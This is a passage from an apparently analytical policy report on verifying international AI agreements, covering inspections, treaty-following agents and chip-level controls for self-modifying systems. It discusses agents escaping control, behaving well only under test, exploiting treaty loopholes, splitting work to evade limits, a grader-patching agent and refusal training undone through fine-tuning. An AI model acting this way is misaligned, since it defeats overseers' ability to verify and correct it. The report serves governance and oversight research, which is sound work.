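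The leaders may have agreed on more than this in private. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Bessent's statement after the talks that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person's involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. It is very hard to hold either side to a promise recorded only in one side's recollection. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also adopt "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details of their content, timing or application. Beijing's account of the Shenzhen meeting promised greater cooperation on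 AI. Washington had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA before the meeting that a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Kyle Chan of Brookings, who also spoke to VOA, expected a higher bar, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger could apply to a self-modifying agent that has started to behave badly before it hurts anyone, while Chan's would apply only afterwards. Neither would cover a system that improves itself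 without causing an incident.

The channel would probably be most useful for establishing who was responsible. If an agent from an American lab broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick and credible message that it was an accident could prevent retaliation. The channel provides no way to decide that a rule has been broken or to penalise anyone. Adding one might make the channel work less well, because governments would report fewer accidents if each report led to a punishment. American aviation regulators faced the same problem and waive some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes.

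The US government seems unlikely to want much more than a channel for dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, VOA reported.

### Checking from outside the chip

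Verification means that someone other than the company checks whether it is keeping a commitment. Engineers can build some checks into AI chips, but others need no special hardware. The simplest is a declaration, in which a company or state lists its data centres, chips and large training runs. A declaration alone proves nothing, but inspectors can compare it with what they find, and making a false declaration is easier to condemn than making none.

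Inspectors can visit a data centre and count the chips. Satellites can spot the building and its cooling equipment, and electricity records show roughly how hard the hardware is working. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a realistic rate for the chips companies were installing in 2023. With cooling and other equipment, it would draw about 140 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. It could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's systemic-risk threshold, in just under three days.

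The same figures show that these methods can miss self-modification. The agent in the earlier example fine-tunes its model every night with 10²³ operations, which would occupy this data centre for about 42 minutes. An electricity meter would show that the chips were busy, but not whether they were training a model or serving customers. Rewriting the agent's tools would barely register. Monitoring the network inside the building could help, because thousands of chips training a model together exchange data in different patterns from those of ordinary use. But that requires equipment on site, and a company would worry about what else the equipment might reveal.

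Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, examined how much outsiders could detect without such access. They interviewed 14 practitioners in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and nuclear non-proliferation, and identified 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. They rated two traces high for both feasibility and value: transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient behaviour, and outputs that do far more than the task required. They rated detecting an AI system that is copying itself across the internet low for feasibility, but high if a regulator could obtain data from the companies that host it.

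The strongest lead Bollinger and colleagues found was network traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. An escaped agent that still depends on one of these models must keep contacting it, and someone could notice the traffic. A system in internal deployment, however, can use its developer's servers without sending anything outside, and it has no public users to post transcripts. They acknowledge that companies hold many of the most informative traces, that open sources can't detect a loss of control in real time, and that they had no confirmed real-world case to test their methods on.

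Whistleblowers are probably the best source on self-modification for an outsider without access, because they can report things that leave no physical trace, such as a new scaffold that has made a model much more capable. They need legal protection and somewhere to take their concerns, which the EU's new channel and California's law partly provide. A Chinese or American employee who reported a breach to a foreign inspectorate might face prosecution at home, so an international agreement would need a clause protecting such reports. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will see it closely enough to know that something is wrong.

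### Embedded evaluators

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would avoid many of these problems, because they would work inside the company.

An embedded evaluator should meet the conditions that auditing experts have set for outside assessors. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors need to examine a model's internal workings as well as question it, and to see information such as the training methods, the data and the company's own test results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) called for independent auditors with deep but secure access to non-public information. They proposed four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. An agreement between rivals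 would need a level near the top.

Continuous access matters more than usual for a self-modifying system, because an evaluator who visits twice a year will test two versions out of hundreds. To be useful, the evaluator would have to know what the agent is allowed to change, test the version in use, and read logs that neither the agent nor its operators can alter. The contract would also have to let the evaluator report problems to outsiders without the company's approval. Otherwise, the arrangement would improve the company's own knowledge but do little for anyone else.

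Two hostile governments can accept a permanent foreign presence at a sensitive site. Under a 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles, the United States stationed inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union stationed its own outside a plant in Magna, Utah, for about 13 years. But those inspectors mainly checked what left the plants, and they didn't need to learn how the other side designed its missiles. When a developer deploys AI internally, no product leaves the site for inspectors to check, so an evaluator has to see the work itself, including methods that are highly valuable to competitors.

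### What nuclear inspectors count

People who want an international AI agency often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. States declare their material, and inspectors weigh it, take samples, attach seals and install cameras. Then they check the books:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

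The agency worries when the result approaches a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). It aims to detect a diversion within about a month when the material, such as separated plutonium, could quickly be turned into a weapon.

This method already works poorly at very large plants. At a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of only 1% could leave 80 kilograms unaccounted for, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore rely on cameras and a constant presence as well as accounting records.

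Computing power is the nearest counterpart to plutonium. It is expensive, frontier training needs a lot of it, and only a few companies can make the best chips. An inspector could estimate undeclared use by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours they ran, then subtracting the declared uses. The data centre described above can do about 10²⁶ operations a month. An inspector who could account for its use to within 5% could still miss 5 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for fifty of the agent's nightly fine-tuning runs.

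The comparison also fails in ways that better record-keeping can't fix. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, but the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later, and an agency that watched only for runs of 10²⁶ or more would miss it. Improvements from a better scaffold need no large training run. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find with a cloth swab years later, but a finished computation leaves nothing on the chip.

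The IAEA is also a discouraging model for the last two steps. An Iranian opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. The agency's board formally found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. The sanctions came 52 months after the revelation, long enough for a capability that doubles every four months to double thirteen times. Some of the delay came from negotiations that might have settled the matter, so a faster process would not necessarily have been better, but for AI, a finding that arrives after thirteen doublings would concern a system that no longer exists.

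Any of the Security Council's five permanent members could have vetoed those sanctions. The United States and China are both permanent members, and both are among the five recognised nuclear powers, which accept IAEA inspections only at sites they volunteer. An AI agency built on the same plan would have the least power over the two countries that matter most, so the bilateral missile treaty is a better precedent for them.

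### How ready the methods are, and what they would cost

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND study, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concluded that states could eventually check each other's large-scale AI work in six largely independent ways. One relies on features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. Because the methods overlap, a cheat would have to defeat several at once. But companies and governments have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. The study also concerns work that uses thousands of high-end chips, so the small changes an agent makes to itself would mostly fall outside it.

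Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agreed that many ideal technical solutions are not feasible yet. They were more hopeful about the near term, because physical access can often replace missing technology. If a government can't prove remotely what its data centre is doing, it can let inspectors in. On this view, governments could use these methods as soon as they were worried enough, and the delay is political. Bollinger and colleagues similarly thought a first international monitoring service could begin now with philanthropic money, and considered steady funding from outside the industry the most useful step.

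Firm estimates of cost are scarce, but the IAEA's spending is a rough guide. It spends something like €150 million a year from its regular budget on inspections and related work across more than 180 states, an eighth of the maximum EU fine for the company with a €40 billion turnover. An AI inspectorate would have far fewer sites to visit but would need people whom AI companies pay extremely well. Even if it cost several times as much as the IAEA's work, money would probably not be the main obstacle. The bigger problem is secrecy, because any check that gives a rival more evidence of compliance may also reveal more about how to build the system.

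### Enforcing the laws that already exist

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch would rather see governments enforce existing laws than negotiate a new agreement, according to cash.ch. He thinks politicians overlook that they are losing control of AI companies, not of the technology. He also wants governments to make developers liable, and expects the threat of prison or large fines to end the companies' irresponsible behaviour quickly.

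The four steps show why this argument is serious. The Commission can demand evidence, decide that a company has broken the law and fine it, while the Call's proposed institution has no staff, rules or penalties. Diplomats could spend years creating an agency weaker than the Commission is today. The AI Act also covers any developer outside the EU that puts a model on the European market.

Existing laws may be less ready than Spielkamp suggests. The Convention on Cybercrime, which many countries' hacking laws build on, requires states to criminalise unauthorised access "committed intentionally". An engineer who carelessly gave an agent too much access probably didn't intend the break-in, and an agent can't stand trial. Prosecutors could look for laws on negligence, and victims could sue for damages, but executives seem unlikely to go to prison unless someone knew what the agent would do. The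 AI Act's exemption for testing is uncertain. The Commission also has to consider how the US government would respond, since, as Bloomberg noted, Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

The strongest reply is that these laws apply only within a jurisdiction's borders or market. Australia can investigate how an OpenAI agent got into its Medicare portal, but OpenAI holds the logs in the United States. Australian police can ask for American help because both countries belong to the cybercrime convention. China does not, so a similar request after an attack by a Chinese agent would depend on Beijing's goodwill. A developer that sells nothing in Europe has little to fear from a European fine, and no EU or Californian law gives anyone the right to enter a data centre in a country that refuses access.

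Spielkamp's approach is therefore better for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell in Europe and have already told the public about their break-ins. Governments could apply it now without giving up on an agreement, and a few decided cases would show negotiators which duties are clear enough to enforce. But the approach can't reassure the US government about a laboratory in Shenzhen, or the Chinese government about one in San Francisco. For that, each government would have to let outsiders inspect the laboratories in its own country.

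## Building compliance into the AI system

If no one can punish a government for breaking an agreement on AI, perhaps the government's own AI agents could refuse to help break it. An official who wanted to exceed an agreed limit would have to do the work without the agents, or find others that don't refuse. Lawyers have developed this idea in the most detail, first for national law and then for treaties. Courts and inspectors would have less to do than under ordinary enforcement, but the engineers who build the agents would have much more to do, especially if the agents can rewrite themselves.

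### Law-Following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes settings should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". They worry most about governments using them, because human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders and an AI henchman wouldn't. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent there, since immunity rules often protect officials and the state. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to require this design and to impose legal duties on the agents directly.

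An agent can have duties without having a person's rights. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) found a partial precedent for this in Spanish law, which recognises some entities that lack full legal personality. She was more doubtful about the engineering needed to build compliance into an AI system.

Older proposals had programmers translate a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read a statute in ordinary language, look up changes to it and reason about a case that nobody foresaw. But compliance then depends on the model's judgement, and nobody can list in advance what it will refuse. Much of this is still being researched. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise three days of discussion among more than forty scholars, who did not try to reach a consensus.

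### Treaty-Following AI, step by step

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, apply the same idea to agreements between states. Their scheme works roughly like this:

1. States agree on a text that limits what their AI agents may do.
2. Each state trains its agents to respect the text, or configures them to consult it while they work.
3. Before accepting a goal or taking an action, an agent looks for provisions that it might breach.
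4. If a provision is doubtful, the agent works through the plausible readings and consults any other sources the states have approved, such as a tribunal's rulings.
5. The agent estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and compares this with the level of legal risk that the states have agreed to accept.
6. If the risk is low enough, the agent proceeds. Otherwise it refuses, and may suggest a lawful alternative.

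A full legal analysis before every action would be slow and expensive. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could save it for doubtful cases, reuse stored reasoning from similar cases, or ask a specialised legal agent. People, too, rarely consult a lawyer about routine actions.

Maas and Olasunkanmi briefly consider a version in which states sign a non-binding statement instead of a treaty and have their AI agents follow it as strictly as if it were law. A state that violated the statement would face no legal consequence, but its own agents would refuse to take part. This could give the statement some practical force without a parliament having to ratify it.

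The declarations that governments have signed so far contain little that an agent could act on. Under the Call for Control, states should "explore creating" an institution, which gives an agent no basis for refusing to do anything. The Paris Declaration is slightly better, because an agent might refuse on its basis to help a developer disable an off-switch. A non-binding text would need to be far more precise than either before an agent could apply it.

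### What the design is meant to fix

Maas and Olasunkanmi expect three obstacles to agreements on advanced AI, one of which is intrusive monitoring. Each state wants to know what the other's agents are doing, but inspections can reveal secrets. If the agents refuse forbidden orders, inspectors can check how the agents are built instead of reading every order officials give. That would make inspections less intrusive, though still not easy.

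Another obstacle is that a state that leads in AI might promise to share the benefits with a state that is behind, then stop once its lead is so large that nobody can object. Maas and Olasunkanmi think AI agents could make such promises nearly irrevocable. This is the least convincing part of the proposal, because the leading state can turn off the agents that make the payments. Agents that resisted being turned off would keep the promise, but governments want off-switches so that they can stop agents that resist them.

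The remaining obstacle is that agents may exploit loopholes, with or without orders. A loyal agent might break a treaty on its own initiative to benefit its state, and other governments would have trouble telling whether anyone had ordered the breach. Human officials may leak a secret breach to the press or fear prosecution for it, but an AI agent has less reason to do either. Maas and Olasunkanmi also cite experiments in which people were more dishonest when they delegated a task to an AI agent, and AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

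*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a thought experiment in which someone gives an AI system the world's financial data and all its laws, then tells it to make as much money as it legally can. The system would probably find new loopholes, some too complicated for people to notice. An agent that follows only the letter of a treaty could exploit loopholes in the treaty the same way, so it also has to follow the treaty's purpose.

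### How an agent would interpret a treaty

The usual rules for interpreting treaties come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An interpreter reads the terms in good faith and gives them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties, their practice in applying the treaty, and other relevant rules of international law. If the meaning is still unclear or the result is absurd, the interpreter may consult the record of the negotiations.

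These rules don't specify who the interpreter must be, so Maas and Olasunkanmi see nothing in them that excludes an AI system. The system's interpretations would guide its own conduct and bind nobody else. They advise drafters to state the treaty's purpose clearly, because an agent that sees only a list of limits cannot recognise a loophole.

The parties' practice is a riskier source, since someone could fake evidence of it. According to the studies that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, a network of websites called Pravda published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. Leading chatbots later repeated false claims from such material at least a third of the time. A government could similarly publish invented examples of how states apply a treaty. Agents could avoid most of this risk by relying only on authenticated records. States may also write special definitions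 into the treaty, or set up a tribunal that rules on hypothetical cases before any agent encounters them.

Honest differences in interpretation are harder to remove. Government lawyers often look for the most favourable reading they can defend, and governments will probably want their AI agents to do the same. Two states' agents could then apply the same clause differently. Maas and Olasunkanmi would tolerate small differences, which seems reasonable for most treaties. But under a limit on AI research, even a slightly looser reading could give one state a lead that grows.

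### An order to exceed a research limit

Suppose two states agree that no agent may run an automated AI research programme that uses more than 10²⁵ operations in a month. Their stated purpose is to prevent AI systems from building successors faster than people can review them. An official orders an agent to run forty experiments on the design of its successor, each using 5 × 10²³ operations. Together they would use 2 × 10²⁵, twice the limit, but the official describes them as forty separate programmes.

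The agent notices that the order may conflict with the limit, and that the treaty doesn't define "programme". The word could ordinarily cover one experiment or many. But all forty experiments serve the same goal, and the later ones build on the results of the earlier ones. Treating them as separate would defeat the treaty's purpose, because anyone could evade the limit by dividing a project into small enough pieces. The agent estimates a 90% chance of a breach, while the states have agreed to accept 5%. It refuses the order and offers to run twenty of the experiments, which would use exactly 10²⁵ operations.

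The official could then give twenty experiments to each of two agents that have no information about each other. Each would classify its own share as lawful. Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise this problem with groups of agents, each of which may conclude that only the others are doing anything wrong. The states could require every agent to check a shared register of experiments before starting one.

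The official could also order the agent to improve its own scaffold, and a limit that counts operations would allow this. An agent that took the purpose seriously might still hesitate, but the drafters can't rely on that, so they would have to write the limit to cover such changes.

### Who answers for the agent's acts

If the agent runs all forty experiments anyway, it is not obvious that its state has broken the treaty. International law holds states responsible for the acts of their organs, even when an official exceeds his authority, and for the acts of people under their instructions or control. The UN's International Law Commission set out these rules in 2001 with people in mind, and its commentary requires an act of a state to involve "some action or omission by a human being or group".

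Maas and Olasunkanmi think this requirement can accommodate AI agents, because people deploy an agent, instruct it and supply its computing power, so some human action is always involved. They reject making agents legal persons under international law, because that would separate an agent from its state and let the state avoid blame. They prefer to treat the agent's acts as the state's own, ideally under a treaty clause that says so.

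Such a clause would also close a loophole that an agent might find by itself. The agent could argue that the treaty doesn't bind it because it never signed the treaty and is not an organ of a state that did. But if the text is only a non-binding declaration, settling legal responsibility adds little.

### Companies' agents and respect for sovereignty

Maas and Olasunkanmi limit their proposal to agents that states deploy. This is a serious limitation for recursive self-improvement, because companies do most of the frontier research, on their own servers and with their own models. States could legally require companies to build treaty-following agents. Companies could also agree on common rules for their agents without waiting for a treaty.

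Developers would probably put such rules in their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Patell and Guest propose that American developers include respect for other countries' sovereignty there. The United States has already promised in the UN Charter to respect sovereignty, and a model that followed this promise would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. Patell and Guest think the clause would be a useful signal of American intentions even if it were fairly easy to get around, and a stronger one if removing it required a formal process.

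They also consider a far more ambitious version, in which every American AI system would always refuse, whoever gave the order. Nobody knows how to build this. It might also block a lot of useful work, since research that looks harmless can contribute to a weapon. A model would have to either refuse much ordinary science or help with some projects that later threaten another country.

A limit on self-improvement could go into a model specification in the same way. The companies that signed the Paris Declaration could all publish the same clause, and outsiders could compare the wording. But the published specification may not describe the version a company uses for its own research, which is the version that matters most here.

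### How well models follow written rules

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents obey EU law when nobody asks them to break it. The researchers wrote 60 ordinary requests and expanded them to 600, covering data protection, copyright, discrimination, competition, consumer protection and scientific misconduct. An agent could complete each task lawfully or unlawfully. A program checked the agent's instructions to its software tools against a list of unlawful choices.

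| Model | Lawful actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3% | 46.1–64.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7% | 44.5–60.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.2–58.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 45.4% | 37.4–53.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.1% | 36.2–54.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 40.6% | 32.3–49.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 29.0–47.3% |

The intervals overlap too much for the ranking to mean much, and the larger Qwen models did worse than the smallest. Lichkovski and colleagues then put the text of the relevant laws into Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions and told it to comply, which made almost no difference. They tried this with only one model, but the result is discouraging for treaty-following AI, because the easiest way to build such an AI is to give it the treaty's text.

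The researchers chose situations where a breach was tempting, so these scores don't mean that the agents broke the law in half of their everyday work. They also discarded trials in which an agent didn't use the necessary tool, leaving only about 30% of trials in the most affected category. All seven models are well behind those of late 2026.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tend to prioritise finishing the task over complying with American copyright law. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, also did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) points out that an agent's final answer can't show whether the agent checked that it had permission or took more data than it needed. The paper's test, MAC-Bench, therefore examines every step of tasks in which following the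 rules makes success harder.

AI systems seem better at reading law than at obeying it. Maas and Olasunkanmi report an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. The arguments received average to superior scores, including a few that were nearly perfect, although the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. In another experiment, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law, unwritten rules that arise from what states do. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers, but further questioning showed that they had not used it and had relied on sources such as reports by non-profits.

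A plausible legal explanation is weak evidence of how an agent reached its decision. Training can make such explanations less reliable, because models learn to give answers their users like. An agent working for a government may learn to find that government's plans lawful.

### Whether the rule survives self-modification

An agent that obeys a rule may stop obeying it after modifying itself. Even ordinary training can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave models 330 harmful requests before and after further training. When they trained a small Llama 2 model on a common set of harmless instructions, the share of requests it fulfilled rose from under 1% to about 16%. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, removed most of its safeguards.

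People chose the training material in those experiments. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead tested agents that change themselves, including a programming agent that stores its past attempts at software problems and draws on them later. The agent refused about 99% of requests for malicious code before it built up this memory and only about 55% afterwards, although its weights had not changed. Telling it to treat its memories only as reference material recovered some of the loss, but far from all of it.

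Both studies used older models and measured whether they refused harmful requests, not whether they complied with a treaty. Still, the studies show that a restraint can weaken without anyone trying to remove it, and that checking only the weights would miss some of that weakening.

Small risks add up in an agent that changes every night. Suppose each change has a 99.9% chance of leaving a rule intact, and nobody repairs the damage if it doesn't. The chance that the rule survives a year is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. If the nightly chance is 99%, the chance of surviving the year falls to under 3%.

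Engineers could try to protect the rule in three ways:

| Design | What the agent may change | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside veto | Anything except the rule and the program that applies it | A check on each restricted action | It stops only actions that need its permission |
| Certification | Anything, but the new version can't run until it passes | Thousands of tests per version | Tests can miss rare or hidden failures |
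| Proof | Only what it can prove will preserve the rule | Most changes become impossible | Nobody can write such proofs for a modern model |

### An outside veto

In this design, the rule and the power to refuse stay on a separate machine that the agent can't write to. The agent may rewrite its notes, tools, scaffold and even its weights, but it must request permission from that machine before doing anything restricted. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest a similar design, in which every agent must connect to a certified server that could audit the agents' legal judgements or block forbidden actions.

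Enforcement by a separate machine suits a limit on AI research fairly well, because large experiments need computing power. If that machine holds the only key to the data centre's job queue, it can add up the operations and refuse any request that would exceed the limit. It doesn't have to interpret the agent's reasoning, and it works the same way on every version of the agent.

The veto works less well when the rule requires judgement. To decide whether forty experiments count as one programme, the machine needs an AI model, which may be less capable than the agent it is checking. An agent that improves every week could learn which descriptions the machine approves. The veto also doesn't prevent scaffold changes that need no permission. In addition, whoever runs the data centre can copy the key.

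The boundary between the code an agent can edit and the code it can't also needs care. The agent in AIDE² that patched its own grading script was fixing a real bug, but an agent that can edit the code around a veto may be able to change the inputs the veto checks.

### Certification of each version

Another possibility is to freeze the agent between tests. It proposes a new version of itself, an independent body tests that version, and the old one keeps running until the new one passes. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider locking certified models against changes in this way. The certified version would need to include the agent's memory and tools, given what happened to the programming agent.

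To be 95% confident that a version breaks the rule in fewer than one in 1,000 relevant cases, a tester needs to run about 3,000 varied cases without a failure. Computers can run that many overnight, but someone has to write realistic cases and keep them secret. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect a single agent to make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. An agent that fails once in every 1,000 relevant decisions would still break the rule about 100 times in 100,000.

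Certifying an agent every night would slow its improvement, which some governments might see as an advantage. It would do little about an agent that builds a separate successor. Patell and Guest consider an agent that refuses to help build any model that lacks the same guarantee, so that each generation passes the rule to the next. They think building such an agent would be extremely difficult. The agent would also have to resist changes to its goals, but engineers need to be able to change those goals if they turn out to be wrong.

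### Proof and the Gödel machine

Tests can always miss something, so the strictest design requires proof. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, starts with a formal description of its own code, hardware, surroundings and goal. Part of the machine then searches for a proof that making a particular change now would serve the goal better than continuing to search.

Engineers could adapt this to a treaty by instead requiring a proof that the new version will never take a forbidden action. If every version met this condition and the formal description was correct, the rule would have a 100% chance of surviving each night, and so would survive any number of changes.

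Getting the description right is probably the hardest part. Someone would have to define "automated AI research programme" mathematically, along with everything in the world that affects whether an action belongs to one. A proof based on a bad definition would preserve the wrong rule.

There are mathematical limits too. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang show that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement. For most rules about behaviour, Rice's theorem, a standard result about computer programs, leads to a similar conclusion about whether a change preserves the rule. The machine can work around this by rejecting any change that it can't prove safe, but it would also reject many safe changes.

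A subtler problem arises if the successor will write its own proofs, because the parent has to trust that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't establish this in general for its own proofs. A parent can establish it for a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. A fixed checker outside the agent avoids some of the difficulty, because no version has to show that the next one's reasoning is sound.

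Proving things about software also takes enormous effort. One of the best-known proofs about real software covers seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, and it took roughly 20 person-years. A modern AI model has billions of weights, and nobody can state what most of them do.

A veto program could be as small as seL4 or smaller, though. Engineers could prove that it never releases more computing power than the limit allows, put it where the agent can't reach it, and test each new version of the agent for everything the limit doesn't cover. This combination seems the most realistic option, but it would enforce a numerical limit much better than a principle.

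### A state that runs another copy

An agent's owner can defeat all three designs. A state that signs the agreement can show inspectors its treaty-following agents and run an unrestricted copy in another building. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse, so the state wouldn't need to build the unrestricted copy from scratch.

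Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that, although inspectors would no longer have to find out what officials order the agents to do, they would have to find out whether other agents exist. They reply that a state would struggle to hide large data centres. This is a good answer for large research programmes, but small experiments would be much easier to hide. Inspectors would also need proof that the certified model is the one running.

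Even so, the design would make cheating harder to excuse. A state whose ordinary agents exceed a limit can blame a misunderstanding, but one that keeps a second set of agents without the rule has clearly planned to break it. More people would also have to know about the plan, and any of them might reveal it.

### An agent that behaves well only in tests

Researchers have found that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Hernandez Delgado worries that an agent could appear to follow the law while it is being evaluated and stop once oversight weakens. A certificate would then describe only the agent's behaviour in the test.

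Maas and Olasunkanmi answer that states may not need to understand how an agent thinks. They could test it until both sides are satisfied that it reaches acceptable decisions, much as people assess a human judge by the consistency of her rulings without reading her mind. But people have some reason to expect a judge to understand legal concepts as they do, and Maas and Olasunkanmi concede that this may not be true of an AI system. Unlike a judge, a self-modifying system can also rewrite itself between cases. An outside veto depends less on the agent's sincerity, which is another reason to prefer it where the rule is simple enough.

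### Who chooses the text

Someone has to decide what the agents will obey. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate choice than values picked by a company. Maas and Olasunkanmi make a similar case for treaties, because governments have negotiated them and agreed to be bound by them. A declaration has some of the same legitimacy, though it doesn't need any parliament's approval. Neither argument covers countries that had no say in the text. If the United States and China wrote it, their agents could obey it fully while harming everyone else.

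Strict obedience can also be a problem for the states that signed. Officials often ignore a rule that has become obsolete, but an AI agent might enforce it until someone changed the text, which could take years. Patell and Guest warn that a method for keeping a good principle in AI systems indefinitely would work just as well for a malicious one. A tribunal could adjust its interpretation of the rules over time without a new treaty, but Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that this interpretation might drift from what the states intended, and that some states might then withdraw.

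Withdrawal is awkward for this kind of agreement. If a state can remove the rule from its agents within a day, the other parties get only a day's more protection than from an ordinary promise. If it can't remove the rule at all, it has given up control over its own agents. States could agree on a delay of several months between giving notice and removing the rule, which would give the others time to respond. But the delay would hold only if the departing state could not switch to a copy of the agents without the rule.

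## Building compliance into the chips

A state that runs a second set of AI agents without an agreed rule still needs chips for them. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into AI chips that reports on or restricts how people use the chips. It works the same way whichever agents a state chooses.

Chips suit this purpose partly because few companies make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Frontier training also needs tens of thousands of chips working together, so a cheat would have to find many unmodified ones. An agent also can't rewrite a chip's circuits, even if it can rewrite its own tools, scaffold and weights. But firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, is a weak point.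 Manufacturers can update it, and so could someone who stole a manufacturer's credentials.

Most of the mechanisms use digital signatures. A chip holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check which chip signed a message and whether the message has changed since, but can't forge the chip's signature.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorted 20 mechanisms by feasibility in April 2026. Most of those that are ready only monitor chips or support administrative rules. A treaty would most need on-chip metering, proof of what a training run involved, and hardware off-switches, all of which are still in research and development.

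| Mechanism | Added parts | Effect | Who holds the key | Main way it fails | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Software that uses a key already in the chip | Reports roughly where the chip is | The chip; a company or government runs the servers | Someone copies the chip's key | In use |
| Expiring licence | A counter and a licence check | Stops or slows the chip when the licence runs out | Whoever signs the licences | Someone disables the counter or steals the signing key | Research, for enforcement in hardware |
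| Signed records | A meter and a signing function | Reports how much the chip computed, and on what | The chip; the other party has its public key | A state uses chips it never declared | Research |
| FlexHEG | A separate processor in a tamper-resistant case | Reports or blocks, depending on the rules loaded | The parties jointly | Someone opens the case, or the parties deadlock | Research |

### Location checks

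To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a signal and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the signal, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds, and a smuggler could only lengthen that time.

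According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, this method already works on Nvidia's H100 chips. It usually identifies only the country, and it fails if someone extracts the private key and puts it in a device near the server. Chips could instead locate themselves by satellite or cell tower, but they would need antennas. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that this would take two to four years to develop.

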